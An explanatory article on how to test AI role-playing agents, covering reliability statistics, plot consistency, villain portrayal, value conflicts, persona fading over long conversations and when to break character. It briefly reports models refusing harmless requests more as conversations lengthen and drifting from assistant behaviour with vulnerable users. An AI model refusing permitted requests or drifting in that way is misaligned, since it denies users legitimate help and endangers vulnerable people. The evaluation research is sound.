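Finally, both analyses are additive, meaning they give each persona one overall effect that doesn't depend on the other conditions. This matters most for the police study, because a persona can show in how its reactions differ between scenes, as in Mischel and Shoda's if-then patterns. If the Tough Cop is harsh with suspects and gentle with colleagues, much of that pattern falls into the unexplained 57.3 per cent. Yost and colleagues therefore call their figure for persona a lower bound.

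They also argue that the remainder isn't just noise, because only 5.3 per cent of the pairs had a tie for the most common answer. That is weak evidence, because an answer given twice in five attempts avoids a tie if the other three attempts all differ, even though the model is close to guessing.

A study can't measure the effect of a condition it never varies. *Stable Personas* used only a workday task, so any effect the task had on all scores equally became part of the overall average. If the task suited some personas or models better than others, that advantage appeared in the results as an effect of the persona or the model. The 92.3 per cent result therefore applies only to descriptions of a workday, and the same models might keep to their personas less well in an argument or a crisis.

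### Hard scenes and uneven scenes

A scenario can affect a test in two ways. It can be harder for every model, or it can favour some models over others. The second effect is the model-by-scenario interaction. In this invented example, two agents play Pell in four scenes, and each score out of 100 is an average over so many runs that chance no longer matters:

| Scene | Agent X | Agent Y | Scene average | X's lead |
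|---|---|---|---|---|
| The captain wants Moss on deck | 82 | 74 | 78 | +8 |
| A dying passenger asks about his chances | 60 | 68 | 64 | −8 |
| The drunken mate demands laudanum | 71 | 77 | 74 | −6 |
| Pell must write to a dead boy's mother | 49 | 59 | 54 | −10 |
| Average | 65.5 | 69.5 | 67.5 | −4 |

The letter is much harder than the captain's demand, but it is harder for both agents, so the difference in difficulty doesn't change which one ranks higher. The ranking changes because X is relatively good at standing up to the captain. A tester who used only the captain scene would choose X, and more runs would make the tester more confident in the wrong choice.

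This distinction also limits what we can conclude from the police study. Its 38.9 per cent measures how far a scenario pushed all the personas towards the same response. Like the difficulty of Pell's letter, that shared effect would not by itself change which persona is the most conscientious. An interaction between persona and scenario could change the ranking, but the study did not estimate it.

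### A coefficient for ranking models

Generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement, combines these sources of variation in the generalizability coefficient. For a test that ranks models, with every model playing the same scenarios, it is:

*G* = *V*(model) / [*V*(model) + *V*(model × scenario) / scenarios + *V*(residual) / (scenarios × runs)]

*V* stands for variance, and "runs" is the number of runs per model in each scenario. *V*(model) measures how much the models differ in their averages over all scenarios of the relevant kind. *V*(model × scenario) measures how much their relative standing changes from scenario to scenario. *V*(residual) covers everything else, mainly differences between runs of the same model in the same scenario.

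The interaction is divided only by the number of scenarios, so repeating a scenario does not reduce it. The residual is divided by the total number of runs per model, so additional runs reduce it whether they use old scenarios or new ones.

Suppose that the three variances are 16, 64 and 36. These numbers are invented. They mean that the models' true averages have a standard deviation of 4 points, their scene-specific advantages one of 8 points, and the remaining noise one of 6. With 20 scenarios and one run in each, the calculation is:

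*G* = 16 / (16 + 64/20 + 36/20) = 16 / 21 = 0.76

The same variances give the chance of picking the wrong model. Each model's score has an error variance of 3.2 + 1.8 = 5, so the difference between two models has an error variance of 10 and a standard deviation of about 3.2. If one model is truly 5 points better, its lead is about 1.6 standard deviations. With normally distributed errors, the worse model would still come out ahead about 6 per cent of the time. Two other designs do much worse:

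| Design | Runs per model | Coefficient | Worse model leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 scenario, 1 run | 1 | 0.14 | 36% |
| 1 scenario, 20 runs | 20 | 0.20 | 33% |
| 20 scenarios, 1 run each | 20 | 0.76 | 6% |

Repeating the single scene 20 times barely improves on running it once. Even an unlimited number of repeats would raise the coefficient only to 16 / (16 + 64) = 0.20.

A tester with only one scenario would see no sign of this. Within the fever scene, the tester cannot separate a model's general ability from its special aptitude for the scene, and together they have a variance of 16 + 64 = 80. If the tester ran each model 20 times and checked whether another 20 runs would give the same ranking, the coefficient would be 80 / (80 + 36/20) = 0.98. That is correct for repeated runs of the fever scene, but the coefficient for scenes in general would still be 0.20.

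The formula assumes that the scenarios resemble a random sample of the scenes the tester cares about. Twenty variations on the fever scene would share many of its peculiarities, so they would provide much less information than twenty separate scenes.

### When the score itself matters

Shared difficulty cancels only in comparisons between models that faced the same scenarios. It does not cancel when a developer requires a score of at least 70 before release, or compares a new result with one that another team published using different scenes. An easy set of scenarios would then raise the score of any model. The scenario's own variance therefore joins the error in the corresponding coefficient for absolute scores:

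*Φ* = *V*(model) / [*V*(model) + *V*(scenario) / scenarios + *V*(model × scenario) / scenarios + *V*(residual) / (scenarios × runs)]

If *V*(scenario) is 80 in the invented example, 20 scenarios with one run each give 16 / (16 + 4 + 3.2 + 1.8) = 0.64, compared with 0.76 for the ranking. The standard error of a model's score is the square root of the sum of the last three terms in the denominator, which is 3 points. It rises to about 13 points with one scenario and one run, so a model whose true average is 70 could easily score 57 or 83, depending on the scene the tester happened to write.

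### Limits that more tasks cannot lift

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applied this theory to agent leaderboards, public tables that rank AI agents on tasks such as fixing software or using websites. Each agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that tracks the task, gives the model its tools and turns its output into actions. The main data covered 54 models, 13 scaffolds and almost 30,000 task attempts across nine benchmarks.

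The researchers used the same attempts to assess how well each benchmark ranks complete systems, meaning particular pairs of model and scaffold, and how well it ranks the underlying models. The coefficients ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for systems and from 0.148 to 0.841 for models. If a model works unusually well with one scaffold, that is a real advantage for someone who will deploy the pair, but a source of error for someone who wants to know which model is better in general.

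More tasks would do little for the model rankings. If the number of tasks grows without limit while the number of scaffolds stays the same, the coefficient approaches a ceiling:

*V*(model) / [*V*(model) + *V*(model × scaffold) / scaffolds]

Hardy and colleagues estimated that adding infinitely many similar tasks would raise the coefficient by at most 0.10. For Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark that already had 300 tasks, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. The exact values are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, but the formula implies a ceiling whatever the values are.

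Adding different kinds of tasks helped more than adding tasks of the same kind. The researchers projected that spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the coefficient for ranking models from about 0.44 to 0.75.

Absolute scores were less reliable than rankings on every benchmark, and for several the coefficient stayed near zero even with more tasks. The researchers concluded that these data could not support any reliable absolute score. However, the analysis of absolute scores used a simpler statistical model than the main analysis, so the two sets of coefficients aren't directly comparable.

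### Tests with one character

The same reasoning should apply to a role-playing test that has many scenarios but only one character. This is an inference, since Hardy and colleagues studied scaffolds and did not test any characters. Suppose that a developer compares models for an app with thousands of characters, and uses Pell in all 200 test scenes. Some models may be especially good at terse Victorian professionals. More scenes with Pell would measure that talent more precisely without showing how the models would play a cheerful teenager or a vain wizard. The ceiling would be:

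*V*(model) / [*V*(model) + *V*(model × character) / characters]

If both variances were 16, again an invented figure, a test with one character could not have a reliability above 0.50, however many scenes it contained. With four characters, the maximum would be 0.80.

*Stable Personas* hints that models and characters interact. The judges rated Claude's moderate persona the weakest among the seven models, but rated its high persona stronger than those of two other models. However, these ratings measure how strongly a model expresses ADHD, and a stronger portrayal is not always better.

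The ceiling does not apply if Pell is the only character in the product. A studio that needs a model to play one ship's doctor can treat a special talent for that role as a real advantage, just as a company that deploys one model with one scaffold can ignore how the model would do elsewhere. The developer therefore has to decide whether to test how well the model plays Pell or how well it plays characters in general before choosing what to vary.

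### When runs vary more than scenarios

In the invented example, the interaction was larger than the residual. In *EVA-Bench*, Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for voice agents that handle customer and staff requests by phone. The benchmark has 213 scenarios in three areas: airline bookings, human resources in healthcare, and IT support. A simulated user phones the agent with a goal, such as moving to an earlier flight, and follows a decision tree to determine which offers to accept.

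For four systems, the researchers ran each scenario five times and had LLM judges score each run three times. Differences between runs of the same scenario were the largest source of variance for every system and measure except GPT-Realtime-1.5's score for faithfulness to its instructions and data, where scenarios contributed 42 per cent and runs 40 per cent. Overall, differences between runs contributed 40 to 80 per cent of the variance on measures scored by LLM judges and 53 to 100 per cent on those calculated by software. Differences between scenarios contributed 0 to 47 per cent.

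Across the full set of 12 systems, results were unpredictable from run to run. One system built on GPT-5.4 met the accuracy standard in at least one of five runs in 81 per cent of scenarios, but its estimated chance of meeting the standard in all five, averaged over the scenarios, was only 22 per cent.

The researchers also estimated the model-by-scenario interaction for 22 combinations of measure and area. It was statistically significant in all of them but made up only 4 to 18 per cent of the total variance, with a median of 11 per cent. At first sight, this suggests that a tester should spend the budget on repeats.

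However, the interaction needs comparing with the differences between models as well as with the total. In 10 of the 22 combinations, it was larger than the variance between models. Putting some of the published percentages into the coefficient shows the consequences:

| Measure | Model | Interaction | Residual | 1 scenario, 1 run | 1 scenario, 20 runs | 20 scenarios, 1 run each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
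| Task completion, airline | 3.3% | 11.5% | 57.9% | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Task completion, IT support | 20.5% | 14.3% | 46.6% | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Conversation progress, airline | 6.7% | 9.5% | 75.5% | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Turn-taking, airline | 63.2% | 4.2% | 32.0% | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

Repeating a scenario helps much more here than in the invented example. For turn-taking, which measures whether the agent speaks at the right moment, 20 runs of one scenario give a coefficient of 0.92, because some systems were consistently faster than others whatever the caller wanted. For the other three measures, 20 different scenarios are far better than 20 runs of one. These coefficients are rough because they depend on an estimate of how much systems differ, and that estimate is based on only four systems.

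The advantage of new scenarios doesn't depend on these particular numbers. For a fixed total of runs, the residual term in the formula is the same whether the tester repeats a scenario or writes a new one, but the interaction term shrinks only with new scenarios. Spreading the runs across more scenarios can therefore only improve a ranking, although each new one takes time to write.

Testers still need to run each scene more than once. With a single run, they can't tell whether a model is poorly suited to the scene or scored low by chance, or how often the scene goes wrong. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting the intraclass correlation, the share of variance in an agent's scores that lies between tasks rather than between attempts at the same task. Calculating it requires several tasks and several attempts at each.

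It is unclear how closely role-play resembles these phone calls. The callers in *EVA-Bench* follow tightly specified goals, and scenarios in the same area call for similar skills. Scenes for Pell could range from a quarrel to a deathbed, so the interaction might well be larger. A simulated user who improvises would also make runs of the same scene differ more. A tester can estimate both effects with a small pilot that runs several models at least twice in each of about a dozen scenes.

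### When one scenario is enough

Some questions are about a single scene. If a player reports that Pell recommended paracetamol after being asked about a headache, the developer should recreate that conversation, fix the fault and run the conversation again. Testing other scenes would not help determine whether this failure can still happen.

Even this check needs repeated runs. In *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, one configuration attempted 32 combinations of scenario and simulated user five times each. It passed all five attempts for 15 combinations, failed all five for one, and had mixed results for the other 16. If Pell's mistake appears in one run out of five on average, there is a 33 per cent chance that five runs will all be clean even if the developer has changed nothing. The developer would need 14 clean runs to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

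One scenario can also disprove a claim that something never happens. If the specification includes a rule that Pell never lies to a patient about danger, the agent breaks it with a single clear lie. However many honest replies he gives in the same scene, he might still lie in another.

A single scenario is also enough when the product contains only one. If every medical student in an exam meets the same simulated patient and has to break the same news, the examiners need to know how the agent behaves in that scene. They should test it with the different approaches students might take. If they later give the patient a different illness or add an angry relative, the earlier test results no longer apply to the exam.

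## How behaviour changes with plot, moral conflict and length

An agent that plays Josiah Pell for a whole voyage will face situations that don't arise in the fever scene. A player may try to skip ahead in the story, press him to do something wrong, or keep him talking for a hundred turns. Separate studies have found that models have trouble with plot, moral conflict and length, so a test needs scenes that vary each.

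### Keeping to the plot

What a character may say depends on what has already happened. Pell can't accuse Captain Reeve of hiding a case of typhus before learning about it, and he can't forget it afterwards. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models respect such limits in a long game. The models acted as narrators, describing the world and speaking for everyone except the player. A model playing one character can make the same mistakes, though perhaps not at the same rate.

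The benchmark NCP-Bench turns the synopses of 100 films into interactive stories. Each story starts with about 17 facts on average, including some that the player's character doesn't yet know. It also has about 12 commitments, which are rules for how the plot may develop. For example, one event may have to come before another, or the player may have to obtain a piece of evidence by the end. A reference trajectory divides the plot into about 15 steps.

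Another language model plays a difficult player, who makes accusations without evidence or tries to jump to a later stage. In the *Iron Man* story, for instance, the player might announce that Tony Stark is flying away in armour he hasn't built yet. If the narrator plays along, it contradicts a fact and skips part of the plot.

After each reply, an auditing model looks for contradicted facts, broken commitments and player actions the narrator ignored. A conflict ends the run if a second check confirms it. Otherwise, play continues until the story meets all its required goals or reaches the 100-turn limit.

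Six models played each story once. Of the 600 runs, only 3.5 per cent reached turn 100 without a conflict, and only a few met all the goals. GPT-5.2 lasted longest, with 42 of its 100 stories still free of conflict after 20 turns. The most common fault was contradicting a fact, which happened in 40 to 68 per cent of runs, depending on the model.

The number of clean runs depends partly on the auditor. When three different models audited GPT-4o-mini, two each found five clean runs in 100, and the third found none. Still, human experts who reviewed 100 of GPT-4o-mini's results disputed only four. The models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better.

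NCP-Bench also reports two rates for how far a story gets. Trajectory progress is the share of plot steps that the run reached. The other rate is the share of commitments that the run satisfied. These rates give a different picture from the number of turns:

| Model | Average turns | Trajectory progress | Satisfied commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.9 | 9.9% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.9 | 15.4% | 13.4% |
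| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.9 | 10.3% | 5.2% |

GPT-5.2 lasted twice as long as DeepSeek but covered less of the plot. In *Iron Man*, it lasted 73 turns without getting past the first of 13 steps, whereas a human narrator completed all 13 in 19 turns. A narrator can avoid contradictions by letting almost nothing happen. Pell could avoid them too by telling everyone he must see to his patients, so a test should also check that he responds to events and lets the story move on.

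Even the progress figures overstate how well the models did, because they appear to include the opening step. Models that failed *Iron Man* within two or three turns still scored at least 1 out of 13. In a story of average length, the opening step alone counts as about 7 per cent progress.

### Comparing models by genre

Ma and colleagues also broke down their results by genre. DeepSeek made much more progress than Kimi in fantasy, but less in romance:

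| Genre | Films | DeepSeek progress | Kimi progress | DeepSeek commitments | Kimi commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fantasy | 8 | 20.70% | 6.55% | 10.43% | 0.54% |
| Romance | 3 | 19.35% | 25.30% | 19.44% | 15.28% |

A model-by-scenario interaction would produce this kind of reversal, but so could chance. Kimi's lead in romance is 5.95 points averaged over three films, so it could come from a single film in which Kimi got 18 points further, or about three steps in a story of average length. Each model played each film only once, so the results can't show whether Kimi would get that far again. DeepSeek was ahead on satisfied commitments in both genres.

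There is reason for caution in the other genres too. Kimi made more progress than DeepSeek in 7 of the 18 genres, but five of those seven contain three films or fewer. In the other two, crime and thriller, DeepSeek satisfied more commitments. DeepSeek's lead in fantasy is better supported because it rests on eight films and appears in both rates. Kimi's 6.55 per cent in fantasy is about what it would get if it started each story and made no further progress.

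The table therefore can't show that Kimi is better at romance. Someone who tested only these three films, and looked only at progress, would have ranked the two models in the opposite order to the full benchmark. Finding out whether genre itself matters would take many more romances and several runs of each. The genre labels are also imprecise, because each film has two tags and the analysis appears to use only the first, so a romantic comedy could count as either a romance or a comedy.

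### Varying the player and the story

The awkward player accounts for part of the difficulty. When a cooperative player replaced it, GPT-4o-mini's average run rose from 22 turns to 46, and the number of runs that reached turn 100 rose from 3 to 19. The number of runs with a broken commitment fell from 26 to 9. The number with a contradicted fact fell only from 60 to 56, but because the runs were longer, the rate per 100 turns fell from 2.7 to 1.2.

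HiAgent, a memory system that summarises earlier events for the model, cut the number of runs with broken commitments from 26 to 4. But the number in which the narrator ignored the player's action rose from 13 to 38, perhaps because the summaries lost the details of what the player had done. Counting only broken commitments would have made the memory system look like a clear improvement.

The tester can write a short list of what Pell knows at each stage and which events must come first. A passenger might say, "As you told me last night, the captain is hiding typhus." Before the discovery, Pell should deny having said it. Afterwards, he might warn the passenger or refuse to discuss another patient, depending on his profile. The tester should write two versions of the scene, one with a cooperative passenger and one with a passenger who keeps insisting.

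Some character descriptions also carry over to a new story better than others. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) calls a feature of behaviour an anchor if it is always above or always below the average for each story. In Llama, a persona that "prefers learning through conversation" had six anchors, because the model could express it by choosing to talk, while a persona defined by high-level thinking had none. Across 30 pairs of model and persona, the number of anchors explained 65 per cent of the variation in how well the persona carried over. Part of this relationship is built in, since a persona with many anchors has by definition behaved consistently in those stories. The idea is still useful when writing a profile, because a judge can check in any plot whether Pell asks a question before he gives an opinion, but would find it harder to check whether he is "thoughtful".

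### Playing villains

Captain Reeve is a better test of moral conflict than Pell, because playing him faithfully sometimes requires lying. If a passenger asks about the fever, Reeve should offer a plausible explanation and change the subject. A model that has learned to be honest and helpful may have him confess instead.

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, measured how well models play characters of different moral types. They took 800 characters from scenes in novels, with 200 in each of four groups, and told each model to act as an expert actor. An LLM judge listed the inconsistencies in each portrayal and rated each one's severity from 1 to 5. The average scores fell as the characters became less moral:

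| Type of character | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragon | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoist | 2.71 |
| Villain | 2.62 |

Most of the decline came between flawed characters and egoists, who are selfish but don't set out to do harm. A test that contrasts only heroes and villains would not show this. The same pattern appeared with different wordings of the role-playing prompt. Extended reasoning didn't help with villains either, and the average went from 2.59 to 2.57.

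The scoring formula is:

*S* = 5 − 0.5*D* − 0.1*D*ₘ + 0.15*T*

*D* is the total severity of the faults, *D*ₘ is the severity of the worst one, and *T* is the number of turns in which the character speaks. Suppose Reeve speaks six times, and the judge finds one fault of severity 3 and another of severity 1. His score is 5 − 2 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 3.6. If he speaks only three times and has the same faults, he scores 3.15. The 0.45 difference is slightly larger than the drop from flawed characters to egoists, so part of that drop could arise if models gave egoists fewer lines. Anyone who uses the formula should report how many turns each group of characters spoke.

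Yi and colleagues blame the decline on safety training, which discourages deceit and manipulation. They point out that villains with traits such as "hypocritical", "deceitful" and "selfish" lost the most marks. They also compared their villain ranking with Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between chatbots. Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning was in the top rank on Arena but 14th of 18 at playing villains, while GLM-4.6 was tenth on Arena and first at playing villains.

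This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't compare versions of the same model with and without safety training. Some of its results also fit the explanation poorly. Among the ten most common traits, "loyal" had the largest average penalty at all four moral levels, ahead of "cruel", "selfish" and "manipulative". Models may have trouble portraying relationships and complicated motives, as well as wickedness.

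In one example, Maeve, a manipulative queen, wants to talk her way into a rival's tower. GLM-4.6 wrote a tense exchange of hints and provocations, while Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match that made both characters aggressive but lost their cunning. A scene for Reeve should therefore require him to deceive someone politely. If he threatens to put the passenger in irons, a careless judge reading the transcript may find him a convincing villain, even though this is quite unlike Reeve.

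### Choosing between the role and the model's values

*RoleCDE* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) focuses on characters' choices, which can be wrong even when the characters sound right. GPT-4o expanded short descriptions of people, such as a trade compliance officer, into full profiles and wrote a scenario for each. It then produced an ethical value relevant to the scenario and an opposing value for the role. After human checks, the benchmark contained 7,957 pairs of role and scenario, each with an easy, a medium and a hard dilemma, for a total of 23,871 dilemmas.

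The model chooses one of two options and explains why. An LLM judge then sorts the answer into one of four types, according to which value won and whether the model seriously weighed the other. The main result is the share of all answers that favour the role's value, with or without hesitation. This share ranged from 13 to 59 per cent across 17 models, and was below half for 12 of them:

| Model | Choices that favoured the role |
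|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.6% |

GPT-5.1's figure is probably too low. Its four types of answer add up to only 85 per cent, and the figure rises to 29 per cent if the unclassified answers are left out, as the paper's formula requires. The difference from GPT-4.1 is still large, so a developer who replaces one model with another from the same company should repeat the test. Harder dilemmas had little effect. The type of role mattered more in the two small models that Lai and colleagues examined, which favoured the role more often when playing relatives and carers than when playing technical experts or officials.

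A high share doesn't always mean good acting. GPT-4o wrote the role's value to oppose the ethical one, so the benchmark may count a compliance officer who reports a breach as having abandoned the role, even though reporting breaches is the officer's job. Human reviewers checked whether the two values clearly conflicted, but a clear conflict doesn't guarantee that the role's value suits the character. In 32 per cent of cases, at least one of four annotators thought the conflict was less than significant, and the case went to a lead reviewer.

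Testers can avoid this problem by ranking the character's values in the profile before writing the dilemma. They might write that Reeve would rather expose the passengers to infection than lose the ship to quarantine, but wouldn't let a child die to save money. One scene can then test whether he hides the illness, and another whether he stops hiding it when a child falls sick. The judge should score his choice and his reasons separately.

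Training can also change the tendency to favour ethical choices. When Lai and colleagues trained two small models on similar dilemmas, both favoured the role more often in all eight categories. The training had only small effects on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and ordinary role-play, though Qwen's truthfulness score fell by about 3 points. A developer who trains a model this way should also check whether it has become more willing to fulfil harmful requests from real users.

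### How characters fade in long conversations

*Stable Personas* found that judges' ratings of a persona fell over 18 turns, but the topic of conversation may also have changed. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) used a method that removes this problem and extended the conversations to more than 100 rounds, each a user message and a reply.

Seven models played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt and Michael Scott from *The Office*. As a baseline, the models also held the same conversations without a character. The user either interviewed the character about topics such as childhood and hobbies or made ordinary requests, such as for a recipe or a travel plan. The researchers ran each conversation twice, with the user's messages in a different order each time.

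They then cut each conversation at ten evenly spaced points and added the same test questions after each cut, so a change in the answers can't be due to a change in the questions. In a 102-round conversation, the cuts come after 0, 11, 22, 34 rounds and so on up to 102. The answers don't become part of the main conversation, so testing at round 11 doesn't affect the answers at round 22.

The models played their characters less faithfully on every measure as the conversations went on. Their knowledge and style became less accurate, they referred more often to being a language model, and their personality scores moved away from the correct values and towards those of the model without a character. By the final round, the number of word patterns that distinguished characters from the baseline had fallen by 41 per cent. This happened even though the longest conversation was well under the maximum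 length the models could process.

Fidelity fell faster when the user made ordinary requests. Testing a companion app's characters only with questions about themselves may therefore overestimate how long they stay in character when users ask for things like recipes. Larger models lost less fidelity, but the decline was still statistically significant even in the largest.

Playing a character also made the models worse at following instructions. In the interviews, their answers to general instructions approached baseline quality as the conversation went on, but they were also losing the character, so they had not become better at combining the two tasks. A tester who sees instruction-following improve should check whether fidelity to the character has fallen.

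GPT-4o generated the interview questions, and the ordinary requests came from a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Neither depended on what the character had just said, whereas a real player might complain when the model slips out of character, and the complaint might correct it. Conversations this long are also rare. More than 99.99 per cent of those in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, are shorter. The results from late in the conversations therefore matter mainly for products such as companions, where one conversation can continue for months.

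Newer results are more encouraging. In *ANIMASK* (2026), models from six families played characters in simulated story worlds and gave interviews along the way. Their average scores for character traits ended within five points of where they began on a 100-point scale. A model that never received the character descriptions lost 13 points. The models may be better than earlier ones, or a story world may keep reminding them of their roles. Interviews may also hide some fading, because personas in *Stable Personas* kept describing themselves the same way while their behaviour weakened.

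Developers can counter fading by periodically refreshing the model's persona. *AI YOU Town* (2026) repeated the 100-turn test with a memory system that did this. Compared with a single description at the start, it raised the style score by 0.91 and the knowledge score by 0.85. In a second test, a hostile game in which players accused and manipulated one another, refreshing reduced personality changes in three of the four models. It made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had changed little anyway. If a product refreshes the persona, tests of that product should include the refreshing.

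### Choosing a measure of change

To measure fading, the tester needs a baseline for the later behaviour. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) uses the model's behaviour at the first checkpoint, and warns that this measures stability but not fidelity. If a model played Pell as cheerful at the start and was still doing so after 28 turns, it would show no drift, even though the cheerfulness never matched Pell's profile. Comparing the behaviour at each stage with the profile avoids this mistake.

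Questionnaires can also mislead. *Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 100 personas before and after 11 life events, using eight models. The score changes were repeatable, but the paper treats personas' choices in concrete scenarios as a separate dimension of change.

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) offers a way to compare how a model describes its persona with how it behaves. The model rates its persona from 1 to 5 on six characteristics, such as assertiveness and curiosity. It then acts as the persona in two ways, and the researchers correlate the ratings with the behaviour.

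A correlation alone would miss the kind of fading that Luz de Araujo and colleagues found. Suppose a persona describes itself as 5, 1, 4, 2, 4 and 2 on the six characteristics, but its behaviour scores 4, 2, 3.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 2.5. Every score is now half as far from the neutral value of 3, but the correlation is still a perfect 1 because the pattern hasn't changed. Also reporting the average distance between the two sets of scores, which is 0.67 here, would reveal the fading.

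A reasonable test of Pell would present the same few questions and events after 0, 10, 30 and 100 turns, each time in a copy of the conversation so that one check doesn't influence the next. Half of the conversations could be about the voyage and half about whatever else users ask for. Comparing these conversations with a run without the character profile would show whether Pell is turning into the default assistant or changing in some other way.

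### When the agent should break character

Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tested safety. At the start, models playing characters complied with more harmful requests than the same models without a character, but also refused more harmless ones. As the conversations went on, they refused more harmful requests and became more like the models without a character. In the interviews, they also refused more harmless requests over time. Lower fidelity and better safety may therefore both result from the model going back to being an ordinary assistant.

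The study's fidelity score treats every such return as a fault. The prompt told the models never to reveal that they were AI, even if asked, and a reply got full marks for staying in character only if it didn't mention being a language model. That makes sense in a study of fading, but in a test used to decide whether to release a product, it would reward an agent for staying in role when a user needs real help.

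When a user is in danger, the safer rule is for the agent to say plainly that it is an AI and direct the user to people who can help. The user needs to know whether the concern and the advice are real, and Pell's advice would also come from 1853. Some people might argue for staying in character because a sudden change of voice could feel like rejection and end the conversation, but the agent can remain warm without keeping up the fiction. Developers of companion apps should work out the details with clinicians.

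The tester should decide what ought to happen in each scene before running it:

| Situation | Expected response | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| A passenger in the story fears that he is dying | Pell stays in character | Breaking character is a fault |
| The user asks for harmful information as part of the story | The agent declines, in Pell's voice or its own | Score the refusal first; don't penalise a change of voice |
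| It is unclear whether the user or the user's character is in danger | The agent asks directly | Ignoring the signal is a fault |
| The user shows that they or someone else is in real danger | The agent leaves the role and points to real help | Staying in the fiction fails the run |

Safety should be scored separately from portrayal. Otherwise, a good portrayal could offset a dangerous reply in the average, or the agent could lose points for consistency when it was right to leave the role. If the agent leaves the role for a good reason, the judge can score the portrayal up to that point and then assess the quality of the help.

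A fair test also needs pairs of scenes that look alike but call for different responses. XSTest, the safety test that Luz de Araujo and colleagues used, does this with single questions. It includes harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to "kill" a computer program. For Pell, a tester might write ten scenes in which a passenger is in despair and ten in which the user stops playing and reveals a real crisis. Three invented agents show why both kinds are necessary:

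| Agent | Failed to break in a real crisis | Broke character needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Never breaks | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Always breaks | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Usually distinguishes them | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

A score for staying in character would rank the first agent highest, while a test with only real crises would favour the second. Because missing a real crisis matters far more than interrupting a fictional scene unnecessarily, the results should show the two error rates side by side.

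The crisis should come early in some conversations and late in others, because an agent that responds well at turn 3 could respond badly at turn 80. Refusals became more common in longer conversations in *Persistent Personas?*, but that doesn't guarantee that an agent will respond better to a crisis late in a conversation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes research by Lu and colleagues in which models drifted away from their usual assistant behaviour during long conversations, particularly with vulnerable users.

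The simulated user also has to play its part properly. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested the companion app Replika with simulated users over 1,674 exchanges. A checking program rejected 25.5 per cent of the simulated users' draft messages because they didn't fit the persona or the conversation, and the simulator rewrote them. Before failing an agent for missing a crisis, the tester should read the transcript to check that the simulated user revealed one.

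## Testing unfamiliar characters, users and languages

Varying the plot and the length of the conversation shows how an agent plays Josiah Pell in new situations. A developer may also need to know how well the same model would play another character, or how Pell would treat a user from another country who writes in another language. Testers measure this by comparing the agent's scores in familiar and unfamiliar conditions. The comparison is misleading if the supposedly unfamiliar character was in the model's training data, and training data includes many characters from books.

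### How a famous character can hide a failure

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 96 per cent of the first Harry Potter book. Given only a snippet from the opening, the model produced a near-exact copy of all 304 pages, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026). Memorisation varied widely between books and models, but was often high for popular books in large models.

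Role-playing tests rely heavily on popular characters. Suppose a tester gives a model a profile of Harry Potter and asks about his first flying lesson. The model could answer well from the profile or from its memory of the chapter. If it tends to overlook half of a profile, its memory supplies the missing details and the test doesn't reveal the problem. The same model would fail when playing an invented character such as Pell, because the profile is its only source of information about him.

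Remembering a character from training data helps a model in a product that offers only famous characters, but it can also do harm. For example, a model playing Harry Potter at age eleven shouldn't know how the series ends. If users invent their own characters, a score from tests with Harry Potter is weak evidence of how reliably the model will play them.

### Removing the character's name

Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, tested how much models depend on the name. They took the prompts from CharacterEval and from RoleAgentBench, a test based on Chinese and English scripts, and replaced the played character's name with a placeholder meaning "anonymous character". They put the real name back into the replies before scoring them. These are the CharacterEval averages for consistency with the character, on a scale from 1 to 5:

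| Model | With the name | Without the name |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.251 | 3.229 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.907 | 2.913 |
| GPT-4o | 2.884 | 2.792 |

Only GPT-4o's drop was statistically significant. GPT-4o scored lower without the name on all 12 CharacterEval measures, five of them significantly. The largest drop was in how well the character's actions fitted his persona, from 2.839 to 2.607. On RoleAgentBench, an LLM judge compared pairs of replies and chose the named version more often for all three models.

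Peng and Chen conclude that earlier scores may have benefited from memorised names. The direction of the results supports this, but the effect on CharacterEval is small. The method could have hidden some of the effect by leaving other names in the prompt. As Peng and Chen acknowledge, a nameless boy whose friends are Ron and Hermione is easy to identify. The method could also have exaggerated the effect, since a model may play an "anonymous character" badly for reasons unrelated to memory, such as the awkward wording.

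A tester can reduce both problems by giving the character an ordinary invented name and changing the names of friends, places and distinctive objects. Asking the model afterwards who the character is would show whether it still recognises the original. Changing a fact tests more directly whether the agent follows the profile. If the altered profile says Harry grew up with his grandmother in Leeds, and the agent talks about a cupboard under the stairs, it is following the book instead.

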